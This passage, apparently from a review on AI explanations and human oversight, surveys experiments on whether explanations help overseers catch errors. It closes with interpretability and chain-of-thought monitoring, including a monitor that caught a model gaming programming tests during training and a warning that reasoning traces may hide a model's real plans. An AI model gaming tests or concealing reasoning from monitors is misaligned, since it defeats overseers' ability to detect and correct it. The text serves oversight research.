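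The *behavioural value* is the change in real people's average results when they receive the explanation. Measuring it requires an experiment, and it can be negative.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, arrive at a similar measure from philosophy. They judge an explanation by how much it raises the listener's expected reward, so a negative score means that saying nothing would have been better. Their model of the speaker also subtracts the effort of producing and processing the message, which an overseer with thirty scans in the queue has reason to count too.

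The potential and behavioural values can differ widely. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. When people had the AI's help, their judgements contained only about 30%, less than half of what they would have had by copying the AI.

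Guo and colleagues also tested whether explanations work better when they point to information people lack. They had 421 people estimate the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with an AI. One AI used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people could learn little from them on their own. Seeing this AI's prediction reduced people's average error by 6.0 percentage points. Adding a standard explanation, which listed how much each feature had moved the prediction, left the reduction about the same, at 5.9 points. When the researchers also highlighted the features that carried information people lacked, the reduction was 6.9 points. The extra gain is modest, given that the task was designed to produce it, but it suggests that developers should find out what overseers already know before designing an explanation.

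### Hits, false alarms and costs

An overseer deciding whether to stop an AI output faces a simple version of this problem. The state is whether the output is wrong, and the actions are to stop it or let it through. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, and so do Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Stopping a wrong output is a *hit*, and stopping a correct one is a *false alarm*.

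Signal detection theory separates two things that a single accuracy score mixes up. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily they raise the alarm in general. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well candidates check AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas, in which H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function:

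*sensitivity = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)*

*bias = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]*

A positive bias means that the overseer is reluctant to raise the alarm. Whether that is a fault depends on the costs.

Suppose that 10% of a system's outputs are wrong. Each wrong output that gets through costs 20. Stopping an output costs 1, whether it was right or wrong, and prevents the harm. The average cost per output is then

*0.1 × [20 × (1 − H) + H] + 0.9 × F = 2 − 1.9H + 0.9F*

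| Policy | Hits | False alarms | Correct judgements | Cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop nothing | 0% | 0% | 90% | 2.00 |
| Stop everything | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Follow a warning cue | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.66 |
| Follow the cue after reading a persuasive explanation | 50% | 10% | 86% | 1.14 |

The cue saves 0.34 per output compared with stopping everything. Suppose the developers then add a fluent explanation that makes every output look more reasonable. The overseer raises fewer false alarms but also misses half of the errors. The cost rises to 1.14 per output, so the organisation would do better to stop everything. Measuring only accuracy would hide this, because the share of outputs that the overseer judges correctly rises from 80% to 86%.

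Most of the harm comes from the explanation reassuring the overseer. The overseer's sensitivity falls from 1.68 to 1.28, but their bias also moves from 0 to 0.64, which makes them less willing to stop outputs. If the evidence is normally distributed, as is usually assumed, an overseer with the lower sensitivity could still reduce the loss to about 0.74 by stopping outputs much more readily. They would then catch 89% of errors but wrongly stop 48% of correct outputs. Instructions about when to stop an output might therefore help more here than a better explanation.

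An explanation is also worth less if the overseer lacks the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require for effective oversight. Suppose the overseer can stop only a share *q* of outputs, and errors are as common among these as among the rest. The average loss is then 2 − *q* if the overseer stops every output they can, and 2 − 1.34*q* if they follow the cue. The cue therefore reduces the average loss by 0.34*q*, which is zero if the overseer cannot stop any outputs.

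This gives some organisations a reason to put control first. If *q* is one half, following the cue leads to a loss of 1.33. A perfect cue would reduce that loss by 0.28, but making the stop function work for every output would reduce it by 0.67. Once the stop function always works, only better information can reduce the loss further, and a perfect cue would reduce it by 0.56. The better investment therefore depends on whether the organisation lacks control or information more.

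### Four demonstrations

The researchers who developed the value-of-explanation framework applied it to four tasks.

The first demonstration concerns whether to order a biopsy after a chest X-ray. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and not ordering one scores a fixed amount in between. The researchers used blood tests to establish which patients had heart trouble, and they inferred doctors' decisions by applying a rule to written radiology reports. The X-rays contained information that these decisions had not used, worth about 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 1. The explanations, which were heat maps and similar past cases, conveyed little of this information by themselves, so they could help mainly by getting doctors to see more in the X-ray. The demonstration does not measure whether they would have that effect.

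The second and third demonstrations reanalyse experiments with real participants. In a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available information, so explanations could improve them a lot. Heat maps over the text raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and similar reviews shown as examples raised it by 8 points (4 to 11).

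In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. Most people can do this without help, and the explanations offered almost no information that their decisions did not already contain. Accuracy changed little, from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1, even when experts had written the explanations. The framework's developers say it would have predicted this failure. That is plausible, since calculating what information people lack requires only a pilot study without explanations, but they did the calculation after the results were published.

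In the hotel-review study, highlighting words *at random* also raised accuracy, by 7 points (3 to 10), and this interval overlaps with the one for real heat maps. Random highlights carry no information about the review, so much of the benefit may have come from something else. Perhaps people read more carefully when some words stand out, or are more willing to follow an AI that seems to give reasons. A positive behavioural value shows that an explanation helped people decide, but not that they learned anything from its content.

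The fourth demonstration is closest to the oversight of advanced AI. It used two language models, one trained on toxic comments and the other on harmless ones, and the auditor had to tell which had produced a text. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The three most important features contained nearly all the information needed, leaving a gap of about 4% of the total value. Seeing one or two features did not improve the auditor's accuracy. Three features improved it by 2 percentage points, four by 3 and five by 4, so the auditor used only part of the available information.

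But this auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for human judges, and it had also written the feature descriptions. The result shows that the features contained useful evidence and that one language model made limited use of it. How human auditors would do is unknown.

All these benchmarks are also estimates. Almost every review or X-ray is unique, so a naive calculation would let the ideal reasoner memorise the answers and score perfectly. The researchers therefore grouped similar cases together before calculating the benchmarks. Grouping removes detail that real participants could see, so participants might score above the supposed maximum. The researchers recommend that future studies show participants the same simplified information, although this is hard to do with X-rays.

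### Must an explanation let people verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, defend a stricter view of what makes explanations useful. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it allows the person to verify the AI's answer. Their model case is a maze. If an AI says that a maze has a way out, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it quickly and see whether it crosses a wall. (The check works in one direction only, since a bad path does not prove that there is no good one.)

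Most explanations are like a list of what influenced the AI's answer. An AI may call a damning film review positive because the review praises the special effects, and highlighting that praise makes the mistake look reasonable. In other cases the AI is right but its explanation is bad, and a person who notices the flaw may reject a correct answer.

Fok and Weld support their view with a survey of 29 tasks from published experiments. They looked for complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. It appeared in all five tasks where they judged that the explanations allowed verification. It appeared in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well with only the AI's predictions and confidence scores. The pattern depends on Fok and Weld's own judgement about which explanations allow verification.

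The value-of-explanation researchers reject the requirement because they think it covers only what an explanation reveals directly about the answer and leaves out what people can infer by combining the explanation with the prediction and the case. For example, a notice that the haemorrhage tool is often wrong does not verify anything about the current scan, but it may lead the radiologist to rely on their own reading, which may be better.

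They are right about the logic. The warning cue in the worked example does not verify anything, and about 69% of its alarms are false, yet it cuts the cost by a third. Fok and Weld could reply that verification can be partial, and they do say that a drawing of 90% of the path would still help. But if any evidence about whether an answer is right counts as partial verification, Fok and Weld's claim becomes almost trivially true.

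The two sides also use different standards of success. Complementary performance is a demanding standard, and an explanation can make oversight safer without meeting it. Even explanations that allow perfect verification may improve decisions only slightly. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always show whether its answer is right. With its help, someone who is 80% accurate alone would improve to 82%, and someone who is 50% accurate would improve to 55%.

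Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the work of checking an AI against the ease of accepting its answer, and their maze experiments support this. If checking an explanation is as hard as doing the original task, the explanation saves no effort, so people have little reason to use it. This fits Proposition 1, that explanations help by making up for human limits.

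In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models' justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a reader who accepts every answer doesn't score higher just because the AI is usually right. It also gives equal weight to cases that readers judged correctly without the justification and cases they judged incorrectly. Three other language models made most of the judgements, and their verdicts agreed moderately with those of 19 students.

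Training that made models more accurate did not make their errors easier to spot. Zhu and colleagues looked at one small model's wrong answers to school mathematics problems, using those that had fooled readers who saw only the answer. The model's justifications led readers to the right verdict on 72% of these answers before the developers trained it on people's preferences between responses, and on 60% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made wrong answers sound more convincing, as the persuasive explanation does in the worked example.

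Neither rewording the justifications nor adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence solved the problem. Two methods helped, and both used information from outside the original justification. For mathematics, the researchers had the justification rewritten after a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem. For factual questions, they used an external fact-check. An organisation that wants its overseers to catch more errors may therefore do better to add a second source of evidence than to explain the first more clearly.

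### What the framework leaves out

The calculations require a state that someone can eventually establish. For example, a later scan or operation may show whether a patient had a bleed. But when an overseer has to judge whether a hiring tool has ranked applicants fairly, people may disagree about the answer even when they have all the facts. The framework can handle disagreement about how bad each error is, by checking whether one signal is better than another under every possible utility function, but it has no similar method for disagreement about what counts as an error.

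Measuring how much an explanation improves a decision requires specifying the decision, but an engineer may study an explanation without knowing which fault it will later help to repair. Harding and colleagues suggest representing this general usefulness by scoring listeners on whether they can pick a factor that would change the outcome if someone intervened on it. Being able to change outcomes is close to what control requires, though such a test would need a reliable causal model of the AI system. Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions and accept that explanations may be more useful for debugging and audits.

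It makes more sense to judge an overseer's policy by its average results over many cases than by the usual definition of appropriate reliance, on which people should accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Fok and Weld point out that two loan applications may look identical although only one of the borrowers later defaults, so nobody could have known which AI recommendation to reject. But a good average can hide poor results for a minority, such as patients who have had brain surgery, unless someone calculates that group's results separately.

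Finally, the framework measures only the quality of decisions. A patient may want to know why a hospital delayed treatment even if the answer would not change what anyone does next, and an explanation that satisfies this wish has a value of zero on all three measures. Analysts could add a term for it to the utility function, but they would have to choose its weight without being able to derive it from data on diagnoses and outcomes.

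## Do explanations help people catch AI errors?

An explanation can change how confident people feel, how often their final decisions are right, and how often they decide correctly when the AI is wrong. These outcomes can move in different directions. Correcting the AI's errors matters most for oversight, because an overseer can improve on the AI's output only when it is wrong. Many experiments still focus on average accuracy.

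### Experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The 106 experiments, from 74 papers, yielded 370 effect sizes because one experiment can test several conditions.

On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination usually beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One team used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for two tasks. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below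 the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for oversight because organisations often adopt AI for tasks at which it outperforms their staff.

Across experiments, neither offering explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both.

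That is reasonable advice for anyone trying to raise average performance, but it doesn't settle whether explanations help people catch errors. If an explanation makes people accept more right outputs and more wrong ones, average accuracy may not change. The analysis also compares experiments with different tasks, participants and AI systems, and it treats all kinds of explanation as one category. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person may be worth including despite lower average performance if they prevent rare but very serious errors, for example in radiology.

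### Same accuracy, fewer errors caught

An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) shows that an average can conceal large differences. They asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

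| Support | Seconds per judgement | Confidence (1–5) | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 4.1 | 85.7% | about 91% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 4.2 | 83.1% | about 84% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 4.2 | 80.8% | about 98% | about 41% |

Irons and colleagues show only a graph of the share of errors caught, so the last two columns are calculated from their averages for accuracy and acceptance, given that 30% of the answers were wrong.

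People with the explanation caught only about half as many errors as the others, but they accepted nearly every right answer, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Confidence did not differ significantly either. People with the explanation also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, although they rated the explanations as no more trustworthy than other participants rated the article or the paragraphs.

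One part of the experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it was correct or not, so participants had reason to think they were getting an independent check. But the researchers had instructed that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected anyway. The result is a good warning about explanations designed to defend an output, but weaker evidence about explanations in general.

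The type of answer also mattered. For short factual answers, such as a location, the kind of support did not significantly affect accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the explanation did worse than people with the full article. A fluent explanation can make a summary sound right while leaving out parts of the article, and comparing the explanation with the article takes work.

### When people cannot check the answer

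*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an experiment in which high school graduates judged AI answers to physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with no article to consult. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgement. They were split into five groups of 25, one of which saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it wrote while working towards its answer.

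| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures support a weaker claim. People who saw the trace accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but no more wrong ones. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and by that measure the group without an explanation did worst, at 47.3%. The one-sided argument increased the acceptance of wrong answers by four percentage points, and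 the two-sided one reduced it by seven. Each figure is based on only about 100 judgements, so chance alone could easily produce differences of that size.

Participants rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They rated the AI's actual reasoning trace the least helpful. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they did not, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged correctly 67% of the time. A trace that makes no sense to the reader may therefore be a useful warning. But a developer who used these ratings to choose a type of explanation would pick the one-sided argument, which led people to accept the most wrong answers.

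Written reasons may also have backfired outside the laboratory. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises a field experiment by Lane and colleagues (2026) in which evaluators screened innovations. Evaluators made better decisions with AI recommendations than alone, but only when the recommendations came without written reasons, even though they followed recommendations with reasons more often. The summary concludes that the cleanest choice in screening is to withhold the reasons.

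The advice to leave out persuasive justifications may suit screening, where nobody can look up whether an untried idea will succeed. It is harder to apply to oversight in general. Leaving out a justification may stop people from accepting a bad recommendation too readily, but it does not give them a way to recognise one. When overseers can check an output against a source, doing so is better than relying on a recommendation alone or on an argument for it.

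### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

The most favourable recent result comes from three experiments with university students in science and engineering, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

One experiment separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. The task was to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes, as in some intelligence tests. The 27 participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heat map of the image. They could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation, even though their accuracy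 hadn't improved. In the trials that the researchers analysed for recovery from wrong AI answers, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. The sample is small, but the rise in confidence is statistically significant.

A second experiment used harder puzzles of the same kind and gave 100 students one type of support each. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Students with any form of AI support scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, compared with 24.6% for those without it. The type of AI support made no significant difference to accuracy.

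In a study by Cohen and colleagues, students given written explanations rejected a wrong AI answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time. Students who saw how probable the AI considered each option did so 37.5% of the time. Each group had only 20 students, who each faced four wrong answers, so the difference is between 13 and 30 cases out of 80. The test across all four types of support just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The two groups also received answers from different AI systems, the explanation group from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probability group from an image network trained on the kind of puzzle used in the study. Some of the network's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

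The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six of ten questions. Eighty students took part, 20 in each group.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Overall accuracy | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| AI's written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
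| Expert's written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Here the AI's explanations helped students both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Students who saw explanations were the only group to do better than the AI, which scored 60%. They were 24 percentage points more accurate than students who saw only the AI's answers. About 16 of those points came from following right answers more often, and about eight came from correcting wrong answers more often. Even with explanations, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

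The difference in overall accuracy is well supported, but the difference in recovery is less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic for both outcomes, which looks like a copying error.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems because readers can compare each step of an argument with the wording of the question, whereas they have to translate a sentence about a visual puzzle back into shapes. This is plausible, but the two tasks also used different models. Claude had solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles in the first experiment, and for some of them the researchers had to tell it how many shapes there were, so the problem may have been the quality of its explanations rather than their verbal form.

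### Explanations alongside the evidence

The LSAT result fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' view that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking an answer easier than redoing the task. A comparison of the animal-article experiment with the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) also fits this view.

Warren and colleagues showed 208 members of the public eight claims each, with an AI's verdict on whether each claim was true. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

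Explanations made no significant difference. Participants used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty, and 35.5% with neither. They used right verdicts between 71% and 76% of the time. Overall, 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, with 83% doing so in the group without explanations and a little over half in the other two groups. Explanations therefore saved participants some reading without making them measurably worse at rejecting wrong verdicts.

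In the animal-article experiment, people who received the explanation could not see the article, and they missed most of the errors. In the fact-checking experiment, people saw the explanation along with the evidence, and the explanation did no detectable harm. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that designers should put the source within one click of any explanation. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people opened links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time, so ease of access probably matters a lot.

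A pilot study for the same experiment suggests that people may have little need for an explanation when they can check claims themselves. The researchers first asked participants whether each claim was true and gave them unlimited time. Participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took a collection of questions on general knowledge, long texts, science and detecting deception, and selected 191 on which the language model GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The final comparison used 122 of these. People who saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, scored 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the model alone.

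The two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions that the model had answered correctly. On questions that it had got wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points, which could be chance. People also tended to settle on the model's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Since nobody saw the two answers without explanations, the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed.

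Xu and colleagues found that the suggestions helped most when they saved people work, for example by turning a long text into a specific claim to look for. But on tedious questions, people used the suggestions as a shortcut and skipped checking. A design that makes checking easier makes accepting easier too, so it improves oversight only if people put some of the effort they save into checking.

### Probabilities and counterarguments

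Showing the AI's probabilities avoids the problem of persuasive prose, but it helps only if the AI tends to be less certain when it is wrong. On the visual puzzles, the image network often spread its probabilities over several options, but on the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Students who saw ChatGPT-5's probabilities were no more accurate than students who saw only its answer.

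People respond to such numbers. Warren and colleagues' participants used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its stated certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. The researchers had chosen claims on which the AI was right equally often in both cases, so participants gained nothing by considering its certainty. Something similar could happen in practice with tasks that matter to safety. On the three sets of questions about deception Xu and colleagues used, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

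The AI's probabilities can also be used to choose between its answer and a person's. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened on the visual puzzles if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and had otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% because the program would have stopped students from rejecting right answers. But the share of AI errors corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%, because the program would have accepted some confident mistakes that students had corrected. The researchers calculated these results afterwards from existing responses, so the rule still needs a proper test.

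Counterarguments can also make an explanation less one-sided. They gave the lowest acceptance of wrong answers in Palod and colleagues' experiment, though with the uncertainty described above. In a related proposal called evaluative AI, the system gives evidence for and against each option without recommending one. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions compared with working alone or with other kinds of AI support. Participants also took longer than those who worked alone or saw only a recommendation. Arguments on both sides give people more to read, and someone who can't tell which argument is better may not gain much from seeing both.

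A system can also break a question into parts and have people answer only some of them. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini do this and pass on the parts where its confidence was lowest. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by 42 on graduate-level science questions, though the datasets averaged only about 15 questions each. Accuracy did not improve on deception. When the model broke up a conversation in which another AI might be behaving suspiciously, it produced questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none about whether the AI was deceptive. An overseer who relies on an AI to choose what to look at can miss a problem that would have been visible in the full material.

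### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An obvious remedy for relying too much on an AI's answer is to make people commit to their own answer first. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 physicians and an AI that gradually broke down.

The physicians listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half of the physicians saw the AI's classification before giving their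 own. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the AI's classification and could change their answer.

Judging before seeing the AI's verdict did not help. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Physicians could have got every recording in the last block right by disagreeing with the AI, because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong. In that block, those who judged first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's verdict first. The groups' results changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037), in the opposite direction to what the researchers had predicted. The gap in the last block alone is less conclusive (p ≈ 0.09, roughly calculated from the averages).

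The physicians who judged first made initial classifications that stayed about equally accurate throughout, and from the second block onwards they would have done better to keep them. But their confidence in those classifications fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. When they and the AI disagreed, they seem to have doubted themselves. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

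The AI in this trial gave only verdicts, so the trial does not show whether explanations would have helped. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that systems offer cues such as explanations or indications of uncertainty. In Spatola's experiment with the chatbot that became less accurate, explanations seem to have kept people more alert, which gives this recommendation some support. It is unclear whether the effect would carry over from reasoning puzzles to heart sounds. The physicians' trial is also limited because final-year medical students made up 37.5% of the sample, and few real systems go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases.

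Another trial suggests a different reason why the order matters. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a study by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which 70 American physicians worked through written cases with an AI. Their reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that was not significant. But in 58 exchanges that the researchers examined more closely, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when it had been given the physician's list, and in 3% when it had not. Physicians therefore learn little from the AI's agreement if they have already shared their opinion with it. Bihorac, a physician who teaches AI in medicine, would have the physician and the AI each record an impression before seeing the other's, and would then examine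 what happens when they disagree.

### Experts and rare errors

Most of these experiments used members of the public or students, who had no professional stake in the answer. Professionals may behave differently. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists who were right at first kept their answer against wrong AI advice 85.6% of the time, compared with about 70% for the lay participants in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment. But dermatologists who were wrong at first switched to correct advice only 10% of the time. Overall, the dermatologists followed correct advice more often than wrong advice, but they usually kept their own decisions whatever the AI advised.

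Other professionals were easier to mislead. Bihorac reports that Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, and showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the AI had used recovered little of the loss. This may be the most relevant result for the radiology department described earlier, since the participants were clinicians, the errors were systematic and the explanations were a kind that hospitals can buy.

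Training does not remove the problem. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026), which Bihorac also describes, 44 physicians in Pakistan took a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers. Those who then had access to flawed advice on three of six cases averaged 73.3% on a reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was always accurate. In one case, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by citing an electrical muscle test that was not in the case file. An attentive reader could catch this kind of error from the explanation, but only by comparing it with the file. All the physicians took the course, so the trial cannot show how much worse they would have done without it.

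Clinical findings are mixed. Of the 57 studies in the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, ten described overreliance or related biases, while others found that some clinicians dismissed alerts or distrusted the AI. Two found that clinicians relied on the AI just as much after explanations were added or the AI was better integrated into their work.

The experiments are also short. Those on animal articles and fact-checking took about 17 and 30 minutes, whereas a radiologist may use the same tool for years. Over that time, people could learn where a system fails or lose the skill to notice when it does. Bihorac describes a Chinese study in which medical students practised with different AI tools and later faced one difficult case without help. Of those who had begun with a tool that asked them to explain their own reasoning, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could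 ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. One case is weak evidence about skill, but none of the experiments on catching errors measured such effects.

Error rates are a more serious obstacle to applying the results. The AI was wrong on 30% of the animal questions, 40% of the LSAT questions and half of the claims in the fact-checking experiment. Researchers need many errors to measure recovery, but an organisation would be unlikely to deploy a system that is wrong this often. The error rate also affects which aid looks best. If only 2% of the answers about animals had been wrong, and people had caught errors and rejected right answers at the same rates as in the experiment, then out of 1,000 answers, people with the model's explanation would have missed about 12 of the 20 errors and wrongly rejected 19 right answers. People with the full article would have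 missed about five errors and wrongly rejected 90 right answers. People with the explanation would now be clearly more accurate overall (97% against 91%), but they would miss more than twice as many errors. Leaving aside the extra reading time, the article would still be the better choice if missing an error does more than about 11 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. The calculation probably overstates how many errors people would catch with either aid, because people who rarely see an error are likely to stop looking for one.

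## What do model internals and written reasoning add to the oversight of advanced AI?

Checking one output at a time is a poor way to find rare errors, and no user can check how a model would behave in a situation that hasn't come up yet. Developers and outside auditors work on these problems by evaluating the model itself. A single decision they make, such as whether to retrain the model, release it or investigate an odd result, can affect millions of later outputs. They can also examine the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer and its reasoning trace, both of which users seldom see in full.

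### Features and traces

A language model computes with long lists of numbers called activations. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes activations hard to read directly. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, the AI company Amodei heads, used sparse autoencoders to find combinations of neurons, called features, that match concepts people recognise. They found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

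The label on a feature is only a guess about what it does. Researchers can test the guess by strengthening or weakening the feature and watching what changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also trace how features act on one another. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin.

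Two simpler methods also use activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from them, such as whether the model's next answer will be unsafe. Steering means adding a pattern to the activations or subtracting one from them while the model runs.

Reasoning traces need no such tools, since they are already in words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why they may reveal what a model is doing. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information can flow from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text the model has written. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. People can usually read the trace because the model learned to write from human text. The second reason is propensity,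 meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

A harmless-looking trace gives an auditor some evidence that there is no dangerous plan if such a plan would be too hard for the model to work out without writing, but very little if the model could have worked it out silently. Korbak and colleagues warn that even on hard tasks, the trace may contain only the innocent part of the reasoning.

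During training, a trace can show that developers are rewarding the wrong thing. OpenAI had a second AI system read a model's traces and actions on programming tasks and flag attempts to get round the tests meant to check its code. The team noticed two such tricks that affected nearly all the training environments, which is a reason to repair the environments before training continues. Developers looking only at the test scores would have thought the environments were working.

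A release decision requires a more general argument. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) outlines one with two parts. Developers would have to show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without written reasoning, and that when it does reason in writing, its traces remain readable enough for a monitor to notice dangerous reasoning. Korbak and colleagues add that if traces become less informative during training, a developer might release an earlier version of the model instead. A loss of information in the traces can therefore affect the decision even when nobody has found anything suspicious in them.

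Starting an investigation requires less evidence than retraining a model. A monitor that raises many false alarms may be too unreliable to justify retraining, but overseers can still use it to pick out cases for closer reading, or to have the model try again where that takes few resources.

### Understanding a model or judging methods by results

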